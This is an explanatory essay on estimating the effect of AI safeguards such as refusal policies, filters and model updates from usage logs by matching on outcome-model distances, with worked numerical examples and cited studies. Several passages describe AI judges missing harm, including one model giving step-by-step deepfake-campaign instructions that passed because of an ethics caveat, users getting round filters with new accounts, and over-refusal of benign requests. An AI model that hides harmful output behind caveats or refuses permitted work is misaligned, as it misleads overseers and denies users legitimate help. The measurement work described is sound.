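# Estimating the effect of AI safeguards from usage logs by matching on outcome-model distances

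## The problem of measuring a safeguard without an experiment

Companies that run AI chatbots keep changing them to reduce harm. They rewrite a refusal policy (the rules on which requests the model should decline), put a filter in front of the model, or replace one model version with another. A *safeguard* is any such change to a system already in use. Once it is live, the company will want to know its effect, such as how many harmful replies it prevented or how many ordinary users gave up after a refusal.

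The most reliable way to measure a safeguard's effect is an experiment that assigns the safeguard at random. Often nobody ran one, and the analyst has only the *usage log*, the provider's record of prompts, replies and accounts. Matching on outcome-model distances is a statistical method for such cases. The analyst fits an *outcome model*, which predicts the outcome from recorded features of each conversation, and uses it to decide which features matter when judging whether two conversations are similar. The analyst then compares similar conversations with and without the safeguard. *Variable Importance Matching for Causal Inference* (Lanners, Parikh and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general method. No published study appears to have applied it to an AI safeguard, so its prospects there have to be judged by whether its assumptions suit usage logs and how well related methods have performed.

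### What a usage log contains

OpenAI tells outside developers that its abuse-monitoring logs may hold their prompts, the model's responses and the outputs of classifiers (programs that label text, for instance as violent). By default it keeps these logs for up to 30 days, and it leaves out the content of some approved customers. An analyst who starts work two months after a safeguard launches may therefore find no conversations from before the launch, and any estimate covers only the customers whose content is still in the log.

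Providers also hold information on accounts. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT's age-prediction model estimates whether a user is under 18 from how long the account has existed, the hours the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age.

Researchers outside the companies have less detailed data. The public dataset in *WildChat* (2024) has chat transcripts, scrambled IP addresses, rough locations and browser details. Kireyev (2026) notes in *RAW*, a study of how users react to refusals, that the WildChat data also includes timestamps and the exact model version, whereas another public log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has neither timestamps nor any way to tell users apart. An analyst using LMSYS-Chat-1M therefore cannot check whether the refused conversations came from a different month than the others.

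The *unit* is what the analyst compares, which may be a prompt, a conversation or a user over some period. A *covariate* is a recorded feature that the unit had before the safeguard could act on it. Account age is a covariate, but the number of messages a user sends after a refusal is not, because the refusal may have changed it. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, warns against matching on such features.

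### Why there is often no experiment

Providers do run some randomised experiments. OpenAI routinely runs an A/B test before launch, according to its account of a ChatGPT update that made the model too eager to please. A small number of users try the new model while the company tracks ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A small test gives little information about rare harms, though. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. A test that gave the new model to 10,000 users would include about 15 such people a week, hardly enough to tell whether a difference in outcomes was due to the model or to chance.

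After launch, the obstacles to an experiment are partly commercial. A *randomised holdout*, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version, would provide the missing comparison. But *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026), written at Google, lists three drawbacks: the company has to maintain an outdated model, the product differs between users, and some customers don't get the better version. Many companies won't accept these drawbacks, so they release the new model to everyone at once, in the same weeks as the marketing campaign and press coverage.

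Randomising a refusal policy also raises an ethical problem because, as Kireyev points out, the provider must deliberately comply with some risky prompts it would otherwise refuse. Companies that build products on someone else's model cannot adjust its refusals, and nobody can now run an experiment on a model that went out of service in 2023. When experiments are possible, they tend to stay small because they override users' choice of model and so disrupt the service. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) make this point about comparisons between models generally in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*.

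When a safeguard is not assigned at random, who receives it often depends on something connected with harm. According to *Our Approach to User Safety*, Anthropic may temporarily apply stricter filters to users who repeatedly break its rules. OpenAI gives extra protections to accounts that its model classifies as belonging to minors. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may also cut off a customer's access to its most capable cybersecurity models when suspicious activity in the customer's traffic passes a threshold. In each case, the people with the safeguard differed from the people without it before it took effect.

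When everyone gets the change at once, the provider can still compare traffic before and after. OpenAI's 2025 post on sensitive conversations estimates, partly from production traffic, that an update to its GPT-5 model cut undesired replies by 65% to 80% across several mental-health domains. The post describes no randomised comparison. It also reports that clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. These ratings are good evidence that the new model replies better to the hard conversations chosen for the test, but they don't measure how much harm fell in ordinary use. That estimate has to come from the traffic comparison, which is reliable only if the sensitive conversations after the update resembled those before it.

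### Potential outcomes and a worked example

Statisticians define the effect of a safeguard using *potential outcomes*, an approach that Stuart traces to the statistician Donald Rubin's work in 1974. Each unit has two potential outcomes: Y(1) with the safeguard and Y(0) without it. The effect on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0). No log can show this difference for any single unit, because each conversation took place either with the safeguard or without it. The analyst therefore estimates an average effect over many units, and has to choose which units to include. Statisticians call the intervention under study, here the safeguard, the "treatment". The average over all units is the *average treatment effect*, and the average over only those that had the safeguard is the *average effect on the treated*.

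The choice can change the answer a good deal. In an invented example, a log contains 20,000 conversations, half on a new model version, which is the safeguard, and half on the old one. The outcome is whether the model gave a harmful reply. Accounts are either low-risk or high-risk, based on their history before the new version arrived.

| Account type | Conversations, new version | Harmful replies, new version | Conversations, old version | Harmful replies, old version |
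|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 8,000 | 80 (1%) | 2,000 | 40 (2%) |
| High-risk | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 8,000 | 1,600 (20%) |
| All | 10,000 | 280 (2.8%) | 10,000 | 1,640 (16.4%) |

The raw difference is 2.8% minus 16.4%, or −13.6 percentage points. The new version lowered the rate by only 1 point for low-risk accounts and 10 points for high-risk ones, so no average of the two reductions could reach 13.6 points. The rest of the gap arises because high-risk accounts draw more harmful replies on either version, and most of them were still on the old one. Account type is a *confounder*, a feature that affects both which accounts get the safeguard and the outcome.

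*Matching* removes a confounder's influence by comparing conversations that have the same value of it. Assume that account type is the only confounder. The analyst matches each conversation on the new version with a partner on the old version that has the same account type. The new version has 8,000 low-risk conversations and the old version has only 2,000, so each low-risk partner is used about four times. The 8,000 low-risk matches have a harmful-reply rate of 2%, which counts as 160 harmful replies. The 2,000 high-risk matches have a rate of 20%, which counts as 400. The total is 560 in 10,000, so the new version's conversations would have had an estimated harmful-reply rate of 5.6% on the old version. Their actual rate was 2.8%, so the estimated average effect on the treated is −2.8 percentage points.

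To estimate the average effect over all conversations, the analyst also needs partners for the conversations on the old version. At the new version's rates, the 2,000 low-risk ones would have produced 20 harmful replies and the 8,000 high-risk ones 800. The rate of harmful replies would have been 8.2% instead of the actual 16.4%, an effect of −8.2 points. Each version handled 10,000 conversations, so the overall average effect is −5.5 points, midway between −2.8 and −8.2.

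Both −2.8 and −5.5 are correct. The first is the effect on the conversations that the new version handled, and the second is the effect across all the traffic in the log. The second is larger because it gives more weight to the high-risk accounts, where the new version had more harm to prevent.

The raw difference splits exactly into an effect and a bias. Write T = 1 for units with the safeguard, T = 0 for units without it, and E for an average:

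E[Y | T=1] − E[Y | T=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T=1] + (E[Y(0) | T=1] − E[Y(0) | T=0])

With the numbers from the table, −13.6 = −2.8 + (5.6 − 16.4). The term in parentheses is how much the two groups would have differed if neither had had the safeguard, and it accounts for 10.8 of the 13.6 points.

The bias can also make a safeguard look worse than it is. Suppose the provider had moved its high-risk accounts to the new version first, much as Anthropic reserves its stricter filters for repeat offenders. The new version might then have 2,000 low-risk and 8,000 high-risk conversations, and the old version 8,000 low-risk and 2,000 high-risk. With the same rates in each account type as before, 8.2% of the new version's replies would be harmful, compared with 5.6% of the old version's. A safeguard that halves the rate of harmful replies in both account types would seem to raise it by 2.6 percentage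 points. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in software that routes harder queries to a larger model, which can make the larger model look worse in the logs.

Corrections this large also occur in real logs. Kireyev studied whether users stop writing after a chatbot refuses a request. With the model Koala-13b, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompt shrank the gap to about 3 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero, because refusals cluster on risky prompts and people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. The adjustment changed much less for early versions of GPT-4, so an analyst could not have guessed the correction for one model from another. Kireyev compared prompts by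 their general similarity in meaning and by a moderation score, not by a distance learned from an outcome model.

### Why hundreds of covariates break simple matching

Partners are easy to find when matching on account type, which has only two values. Real logs have far more features to match on, and exact matches quickly become rare. Stuart cites a 1947 study in which 671 treated and 523 untreated people yielded only 23 pairs that agreed on six categorical covariates. Twenty yes-or-no features allow about a million combinations, some fifty times the number of conversations in the example, and a feature such as the exact age of an account may never take the same value twice. Requiring exact matches therefore means discarding most units. Stuart notes that the few that remain can be so unrepresentative that the bias may be larger than looser matching would have left.

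The alternative is to accept partners that are close without being identical, which calls for a measure of distance. A standard one is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

D = (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)

Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the lists of covariates for two units, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances across units. The formula puts the covariates on a common scale and adjusts for correlations between them, then counts them all equally, whether or not they are related to the outcome. According to Stuart, it can work quite well with fewer than eight covariates but does worse with many, probably because it treats every interaction among them as equally important.

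In the example, matching could go badly wrong if 199 covariates with no bearing on harm, such as browser version or screen size, were added to account type. Assuming for simplicity that these are independent and normally distributed, two conversations picked at random would be about 400 units apart on the Mahalanobis scale, give or take 40. A mismatch in account type, the only covariate that matters, would add just 4, so it would be almost lost in the chance variation of the others. Since four-fifths of the old version's conversations come from high-risk accounts, well over half of the new version's low-risk conversations would be matched with high-risk ones from the old version, and the estimate would move back toward the misleading −13.6.

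Parikh, Rudin and Volfovsky (2018) argue in *MALTS* that off-the-shelf distances often give poor matches, particularly when some covariates are irrelevant. They instead weight covariates by how much they help predict the outcome, which gives a *learned distance*. Lanners and colleagues build on the same idea. In the example, a learned distance should put nearly all its weight on account type and almost none on screen size.

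Matching on a distance learned from the outcome is a reasonable way to reduce confounding, because a confounder by definition affects the outcome. The distance can leave out a feature that affects only who gets the safeguard, since that feature is not a confounder.

### The argument and its four premises

An analyst who reads a matched difference as the effect of a safeguard is relying on an argument with four premises.

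1. **The safeguard and the outcome are well defined.** "With the safeguard" and "without it" each name one definite condition, and one unit's outcome does not depend on whether other units have the safeguard.
2. **The learned distance keeps every confounder.** Units that are close under the distance are also close on every recorded feature that affects both exposure to the safeguard and the outcome.
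3. **There is overlap.** Units of every kind could have been on either side. In symbols, 0 < P(T=1 | X=x) < 1 for every set of covariate values x.
4. **There is no hidden confounding.** Among units with the same covariates, meeting the safeguard is unrelated to the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0).

If all four premises hold, matched differences estimate the average effect. Among units with covariates x, the analyst subtracts the average outcome without the safeguard from the average with it. Overlap ensures that there are units in both groups. By the first premise, the logged outcomes are Y(1) for units that had the safeguard and Y(0) for the others, so the difference is E[Y(1) | T=1, X=x] − E[Y(0) | T=0, X=x]. With no hidden confounding, each potential outcome is independent of T given X=x, so the difference equals E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X=x], the average effect for those units. The analyst then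 averages these effects over the population of interest.

The second premise lets close partners stand in for identical ones. Lanners and colleagues prove a version of this for their main method. Its estimates approach the true effects as the amount of data grows, provided that two conditions hold. The distance must give some weight to every covariate that matters to the expected outcome, with or without the treatment, and small changes in the covariates must never cause abrupt jumps in that outcome.

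An analyst can check some of this in the log by counting the comparable units on each side and reading matched pairs to see whether they look alike. Hidden confounding is harder to check because the confounding feature is missing from the data. In the account-type example, the fourth premise is that low-risk accounts on the new version were as prone to harmful replies as low-risk accounts still on the old one. Stuart thinks assumptions like this are often more reasonable than they sound, since matching on recorded features also balances unrecorded ones to the extent that the two are correlated. Matching on past violations therefore helps balance users' intentions if the violations reveal them, but it doesn't help with new accounts, which have no history.

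## What counts as the safeguard, the outcome and the starting moment

Matching can recover a safeguard's effect only if the labels in the log are precisely defined. "Stricter refusals" could mean refusing one prompt, a policy of refusing more prompts, or a new model version that refuses more and also writes differently. Each has its own effect, and these effects can have opposite signs.

### One refusal, a refusal policy and a model version

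In an invented log of 100,000 conversations, the outcome is whether the user quits straight after the first reply. The old policy refuses 2,000 of the opening prompts, and the new policy refuses those and another 3,000. Of the 3,000 newly refused users, 30% quit after the refusal, while 20% would have quit after an answer. Refusal therefore raises quitting by 10 percentage points in this group, which adds 300 quitters, or 0.3% of all conversations.

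Suppose the provider delivers the policy in a new model version that also gives better answers, and 1,000 users who would otherwise have quit stay because of them. The version as a whole then lowers the quit rate by 0.7 percentage points. An analyst who compared the old and new versions and attributed the difference to the refusal policy would wrongly conclude that refusing more prompts reduces quitting.

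The effect of the policy follows from the effect of a refusal:

policy effect = share of conversations newly refused × average effect of a refusal on those conversations

Here that is 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 points. The formula assumes that the policy changes only which prompts the model refuses, that it never turns a refusal into an answer, and that users write the same prompts under either policy. The average must also be taken over the newly refused conversations. An estimate from the 2,000 prompts that the old policy already refused may not apply to them, because those prompts are probably more blatant.

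Isolating one change from others made at the same time is hard even in a laboratory. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model DeepSeek-R1 answers medical questions differently when the patient's gender changes. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers across 919 cases. Paraphrasing a sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the apparent effect of gender may have come mostly from changing the wording at all.

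The same kind of baseline would help with model versions. If the quit rate changes by half a point after every update, including those that don't change the refusal rules, then a half-point change after an update with stricter rules is weak evidence that refusals affect quitting.

### Why one label must mean one treatment

*Consistency* means that a unit's logged outcome equals its potential outcome under the treatment on its label. It is part of the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, which also rules out *interference*, where one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* (Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell, 2012) classes the stable unit treatment value assumption among the assumptions about the stability of causal effects.

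Consistency fails when one label covers treatments with different effects. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which includes mothers who continue for three months and mothers who soon stop, with or without supplementary feeding. An infant's weight at three months may well depend on which of these happened. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, though, people don't all have to receive the same version of an exposure, as long as the variation doesn't meaningfully change its effect.

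Differences in how a chatbot refuses do matter. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled study in which 480 people each rated eight replies, with the researchers choosing which style of reply each person saw. Some replies refused flatly, while others gave a reason, redirected the user to a safer topic, or offered general information without usable details. This last style, partial compliance, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The participants were reacting to scenarios the researchers had written, so the figure may differ for people whose own requests a chatbot turns down. Even so, "refused" is too coarse a label for a study of user satisfaction, because two providers with the same refusal rate could get quite different estimates if only one of them explains its refusals.

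When a label covers several treatments, matching estimates a blend of their effects. Suppose a "new version" label covers two configurations. One handles 60% of the traffic and lowers the rate of harmful replies by 4 percentage points, and the other handles 40% and has no effect. If the provider assigns conversations to them at random, the estimate will be 0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × 0 = −2.4 points. This is the average effect across the mixture, not the effect of either configuration, and it changes when the provider changes the traffic split. If the provider instead sends risky prompts to one configuration, that routing is also a source of confounding that the label doesn't show.

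### Silent updates and routing

Providers often change a system without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see without a matching public disclosure. An undisclosed change to a safety classifier counts even if the model stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall found in DeepSeek's public release notes that the name "deepseek-chat" had referred to ten successive releases over nineteen months. An analyst who treated "deepseek-chat" as one treatment over that period would be pooling data from ten releases.

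*Routing*, in which software decides which configuration handles each request, causes a similar problem within a single day. None of the nine model developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined reveals the route in its responses to outside developers. A model's safeguards can also depend on which service offers it. Microsoft's Azure service puts a content filter on OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own developer service does not. Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that chatbot websites consistently moderate more strictly than the developer interfaces to the same companies' models. An outside researcher who pooled these sources under the model's name would mix filtered and unfiltered conversations.

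*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 audit, is the broadest check of what outsiders can find out. It examined public documentation from 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. No provider's documentation let a reader trace a published safety evaluation all the way to the system serving users. The audit also tested some deployed systems and found that their behaviour varied with the language of the prompt, the hosting service and the date. It could not attribute these differences to a particular cause without a public link between the evaluated system and the served one.

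Dated version names are more specific, but one name can still cover many configurations. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months, 69,600 times in all, and recorded the configuration code OpenAI returned with each response. Each of the four dated names, which developers treat as frozen, returned between 37 and 163 different codes. A new code may reflect only different hardware, so these counts don't show that the replies changed.

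A LessWrong post, *the name is not the model*, found that behaviour can differ under the same model name. Its author sent 100 harmful requests to one Gemini model name by two routes, and a panel of 11 AI graders judged that the model complied with 57% on one route and 12% on the other. On the more compliant route, compliance under a single dated version name later fell from 57% to 19% within twelve days, by a simpler measure. The post covers only one model name and 100 prompts, so it shows that large gaps can occur but not how common they are.

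These findings limit outside researchers more than providers, who can record the exact configuration. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform that runs several versions of a filter side by side, never changes a version once it is live, and sends each customer's requests to a particular version. If the log stored the filter version with every request, the treatment would be well defined, but the analyst would still have to ask why different customers got different versions.

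Yang and colleagues list three general remedies for treatments that come in several versions, and all three can be adapted to usage logs. The analyst can define the treatment more narrowly, for example as one model with one filter and one set of instructions between two dates. The analyst can also estimate the effect separately for each configuration and check that the results agree. If neither is feasible, the analyst can report the effect as an average over whatever configurations the provider served under the label.

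To find where one configuration ends and the next begins, an analyst can send a fixed set of prompts to the system at regular intervals. *RADE* (2026) proposes this statistic for two consecutive versions, t and t+1:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a prompt and g is the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If 60 of 1,000 prompts get a different type of outcome after an update, D is 0.06. D does not capture changes in the content of answers, so *RADE* recommends also scoring whether answers are correct.

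Random variation can also inflate D. In the Gemini test, 36 of the 100 decisions to comply or refuse flipped between two runs three days apart, although the overall rate was 57% both times. An analyst should therefore first measure D between two runs of the same prompts on an unchanged system.

### Refusals on Chatbot Arena

The largest public study of how users react to refusals shows how easily the three effects can be confused. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 single-prompt comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where a user writes a prompt, sees replies from two models and picks the better one or declares a tie. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which he then applied to all the replies. It distinguished *ethical refusals*, where the model refuses on grounds such as safety or legality, from *technical refusals*,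 where it lacks the information or the ability. The classifier was right on 88% of the labelled replies held back for testing.

Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons with ordinary replies. Pasch also ran a regression that adjusted for which two models were competing, the type of reply the opponent gave, the length of both replies and their similarity to the prompt. In that regression, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

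The platform, not the user, decides which models compete, but even if it picks both at random, whether a model refuses still depends on the prompt. The 37 points are therefore not an experimental estimate of the effect of refusing. Random pairing supports a comparison between one model and another, with all their differences bundled together. Prompts that draw refusals can still differ from prompts that draw answers, and the regression had no measure of what the prompt was about.

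The potential outcome without the refusal is also vague. The model might have answered in full, or it might have added a warning and answered in part. Pasch found that replies that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27% of the time against ordinary replies, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. The size of the refusal penalty therefore depends on which alternative the provider compares refusal with.

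A strength of the design is that the same user judges both replies to the same prompt. A win rate of 4% against an ordinary reply leaves little doubt that Arena users dislike refusals. The 37 points are less useful for predicting the effect of a stricter policy, because it would mostly add refusals of borderline prompts, and those seem to annoy people more. Ethical refusals lost 55% of comparisons when OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged the prompt, compared with 43% when it had.

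Users may also respond to a policy by changing what they ask. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) studied data from the same platform, now called LMArena, using a *discrete-choice model*, which infers how much people value the features of their options from the choices they make. It covers both a user's decision to send a risky prompt and their choice of which language model responds best, given that a language model may refuse. They found that the proprietary models give better responses but refuse more, which lets weaker open-source models compete for users with risky prompts.

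Kireyev and Vitorino's conclusions about policy are predictions from the fitted model, so they depend on its description of how users choose. If that description is roughly right, a stricter policy would also deter some risky prompts and send others to competitors. The formula for the policy effect omits these changes because it assumes that users write the same prompts under either policy.

### The starting moment

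Each unit needs a *starting moment*, the point at which the safeguard could first affect it. Covariates must be measured before that moment and outcomes after it. For a single refusal, the starting moment is when the model begins its reply, so the analyst may match on the prompt. For a refusal policy, it is when the user first encounters or hears about the policy. Any later prompt may already be a response to the policy, so it is not a legitimate covariate.

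An invented example shows what goes wrong. A provider gives some of its business customers a new refusal policy. The log holds 1,000 conversations from customers with the policy and 1,000 from customers without it, and all of them open with the same kind of risky prompt. The two groups are otherwise alike. Without the policy, the model replies to the opening prompt with general background and the user asks a follow-up question. With the policy, the model refuses and many users rephrase the prompt in milder terms. The outcome is whether the model's second reply contains harmful instructions.

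| Second prompt | Conversations with the policy | Harmful second replies | Conversations without the policy | Harmful second replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 300 | 60 (20%) | 800 | 240 (30%) |
| Mild | 700 | 35 (5%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 95 (9.5%) | 1,000 | 250 (25%) |

The policy lowers the rate of harmful second replies from 25% to 9.5%, an effect of −15.5 points. An analyst who matched on the second prompt would find a difference of −10 points among explicit prompts and zero among mild ones. Weighting these differences by the 300 explicit and 700 mild prompts under the policy gives an estimate of −3 points. This estimate leaves out the 12.5-point reduction that came from users toning down their requests.

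Even the −3 points may be a biased estimate of the policy's effect apart from the rephrasing. Many of the mild second prompts under the policy come from people who wanted something explicit and reworded their request after a refusal, while the mild prompts without the policy come from people who were content with a mild question from the start. Matching on the second prompt pairs these two kinds of user as if they were comparable.

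This mistake is easy to make. A common way to compare conversations is to turn each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the analyst includes the whole transcript, the numbers reflect the refusal and everything the user wrote afterwards. An outcome model may then rank those features as important, because later messages predict the outcome well.

Pasch's regression has a version of the same problem. Refusing tends to shorten a reply, and Arena users preferred longer replies. The regression holds length constant, so it removes whatever part of the refusal penalty comes from brevity. That estimate would be suitable for studying how users react to a refusal as long as an ordinary reply, but a provider whose refusals are short would want the total effect.

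A new model version may change users' prompts too. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 246 WildChat users who began with GPT-3.5 and moved to GPT-4 after the site added it in October 2023. They removed the subject of the request from each user's opening prompts and measured how much the remaining phrasing varied. By a user's last few GPT-3.5 sessions, the phrasing had become almost uniform. The first few GPT-4 prompts differed from those sessions about as much as a new user's early prompts differ from one another, a far larger change than chance would explain.

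The study does not establish that GPT-4 caused the change, and Zhu and colleagues say that the data cannot support causal claims. Users chose when to switch, perhaps because they had a new kind of task, and the same study found that people phrase different kinds of task differently. The comparison across the switch also spans more time than the comparison within the last GPT-3.5 sessions. Still, the possibility that GPT-4 caused the change is reason enough for caution in matching, because an analyst who pairs GPT-4 prompts with similarly worded GPT-3.5 prompts may be matching on something the new model altered. It is safe to match on prompts from before a user's switch.

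Users who never switched have no switching date, so the analyst must assign them one. A natural choice is the date their matched partner switched. The analyst can then match the two users on their history before that date and measure the outcome over the same period after it.

### Choosing the unit when users affect one another

The unit of analysis determines which user reactions the study can detect. Suppose a user gets three refusals, rewords the request each time and succeeds on the fourth attempt. The safeguard stopped three out of four requests if the study counts prompts, but it failed if the study counts conversations. If the user starts a new conversation for each attempt, only a study of users over a period of days would detect the failure. However, longer units leave fewer cases to compare and more time for unrelated events to change the outcome.

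Using a larger unit can also prevent interference between units. On Chatbot Arena, one reply's chance of winning depends on the other reply, which is why ethical refusals win 8% of the time overall but 4% against ordinary replies. The no-interference condition therefore fails if each reply is a separate unit, but it holds if the pair is the unit, as long as one comparison doesn't influence the next.

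Interference between accounts is harder to contain. Suppose a provider puts a strict filter on half of its accounts, and each half would have produced 100 harmful replies a week without it. The filter blocks 60 in its half, but some of the blocked users open second accounts without the filter and get 30 harmful replies there. The log then has 40 harmful replies in the filtered half and 130 in the unfiltered half, a difference of 90, although the filter prevented only 30. Matching accounts on their history would not help, because the filter has also changed what happens in the unfiltered accounts, so they are no longer a record of what would have happened without it.

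If the provider can link accounts belonging to the same person, it can use the person as the unit of analysis. If users share ways around a filter, the unit may have to be a whole organisation or country, and there may be too few of those to match.

Some users leave altogether. If a refused user gets the same instructions from a competitor's model, the first provider's log contains one fewer harmful reply, but total harm has not fallen. This is plausible because Kireyev and Vitorino found open-source models competing for these prompts. Estimating a safeguard's effect on total harm therefore requires data on where users went, since a provider's log can only support claims about harmful replies from its own system.

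### Harms the log misses and judges that favour one version

Even for users who stay, the log doesn't show what happens after a conversation, such as whether anyone followed harmful instructions or whether someone in distress found help after a refusal. Analysts therefore use a substitute outcome that the log contains, and some substitutes are poor. The refusal rate, for example, rises whether a safeguard blocks dangerous requests or legitimate ones. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue in *RefusalBench* that the refusal rate ranks models wrongly on biological research prompts. Their test counts refusals of benign and risky requests separately, using 47 groups of prompts that share a framing but differ in risk.

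Logs are too large for people to read, so providers often have another AI model judge whether each reply is harmful or helpful. The judge's errors are tolerable if they are the same on both sides of the comparison, but a safeguard can change the style of replies in a way that sways the judge. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rate ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users do, with no such gap for technical refusals. A policy that replaced answers with ethical refusals would therefore score better with an AI judge than with users.

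Judges can also miss harm. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a test in which a model responded to a Telugu prompt about running a deepfake advertising campaign without permission. The model gave step-by-step instructions followed by a short section on ethics, and the AI judge accepted the reply because it discussed ethics. One case is little evidence of how often judges make this mistake, but it suggests that a new version could appear safer than it is if it adds ethical remarks to harmful answers.

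Suppose that 4% of replies are harmful on both the old and the new version, and that the judge never flags a harmless reply. It flags 90% of harmful replies from the old version but only 60% from the new one, because the new version adds reassuring caveats. The measured rates are then 3.6% and 2.4%, so the new version appears to have cut harm by a third. Matching can't remove this error, because it would arise even between identical users with identical prompts.

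Simple automatic rules have the same weakness. The Gemini test first measured compliance by looking for a tag that the model was supposed to add to its replies. On one route every reply had the tag, and on the other 84 of 100 replies lacked it. The rule gave compliance rates of 57% and 6% for the two routes, whereas the graders who read the full text found rates of 57% and 12%.

Changing the judge may also change the result. Fasching and Lelkes, in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven moderation systems and found that the choice of system determines what counts as hate speech. The provider should at least use the same, unchanged judge for both versions, because updating the judge at the same time as the safeguard would look like an effect of the safeguard.

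A better protection is to have people label a random sample of replies from each version without knowing which version produced them. If the judge raises no false alarms, the true rate of harmful replies is its reported rate divided by the share of harmful replies it catches. In the example, that is 3.6% / 0.9 for the old version and 2.4% / 0.6 for the new one, or 4% for both. The share it catches has to be measured separately for each version. When harm is rare, this takes a large sample because most of the labeled replies will be harmless.

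## Building a distance from a model of the outcome

After choosing the safeguard, the outcome and the starting moment, the analyst must decide which conversations count as similar. Lanners and colleagues learn this from an outcome model, using a general method they call *Model-to-Match*. Most of their results concern one version, *LASSO Coefficient Matching* (LCM). LASSO is a form of linear regression that sets the coefficients of unhelpful covariates to exactly zero.

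### The method step by step

An invented log records 200 covariates for each of 20,000 conversations, half with a new filter and half without. The outcome is 1 if the reply was harmful and 0 otherwise.

The analyst splits the log at random into, say, five parts of 4,000 conversations, then uses one part to learn the distance and the other four for matching. The analyst needs separate parts because a few of the 200 covariates will correlate with harmful replies by chance. If the same conversations served both purposes, those covariates would get large weights, and the analyst would then estimate the effect from the same outcomes that made them look important. Lanners and colleagues use the smaller share for learning because LASSO needs relatively little data, while a larger matching pool gives closer matches. It makes sense to split by account, so that one user's conversations aren't used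 for both learning and matching.

In the training part, the analyst fits two LASSO models, one to the conversations without the safeguard and one to those with it. Each model's coefficients β minimise

Σᵢ (Yᵢ − Xᵢβ)² + λ Σₗ |βₗ|

The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on large coefficients, which pushes many of them to zero. The analyst sets the strength of the penalty, λ, by checking which value predicts best on held-back conversations within the training part.

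The coefficients then become weights. Within each model, the analyst divides each coefficient's absolute value by the sum of all of them, and then averages the two models' results:

Mₗ = ½ ( |βₗ⁽⁰⁾| / Σₖ|βₖ⁽⁰⁾| + |βₗ⁽¹⁾| / Σₖ|βₖ⁽¹⁾| )

Here (0) marks the model without the safeguard and (1) the model with it. Dividing by the sum gives the two models equal influence, even if harmful replies are much rarer with the safeguard and its coefficients are smaller as a result. The distance between conversations i and j is

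d(i, j) = Σₗ Mₗ |Xᵢₗ − Xⱼₗ|

This is a weighted *Manhattan distance*, which adds up the gaps one covariate at a time, like blocks walked along a street grid.

For each conversation in the matching part, the analyst finds the K nearest conversations with the safeguard and the K nearest without it. These 2K conversations form the matched group, and one conversation may belong to many groups. The estimated effect is the average outcome of the K neighbours with the safeguard minus the average outcome of the K without it. If K is 10, and two of the neighbours with the safeguard and four of those without it had harmful replies, the estimate is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2.

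An analyst can learn little from a single group when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 1%, about 90% of groups of ten conversations contain no harmful reply. The average over thousands of groups is much steadier, whether it covers all conversations or only those that had the safeguard.

A larger K reduces noise but brings in less similar conversations. Lanners and colleagues suggest choosing K by cross-validation or by hand. In *Double Variable Importance Matching to Estimate Distinct Causal Effects on Event Probability*, Li, Lanners and Engelhard (2026) write that standard validation is not feasible for this choice, and recommend considering the size of the data and knowledge of the subject. An analyst can check how well neighbours predict each other's outcomes, but can't check the estimated effect this way because the log doesn't contain the true effect.

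Finally, the analyst rotates the parts so that each of the five serves once as the training part. This gives every conversation four estimates, which the analyst averages.

### A calculation by hand

Suppose that only three covariates are on record: whether the account has a prior violation (1 or 0), the riskiness of the prompt (from 0 to 1) and the age of the account in years. The two models give these coefficients:

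| | Prior violation | Prompt risk | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient without the safeguard | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Coefficient with the safeguard | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Weight in the distance | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

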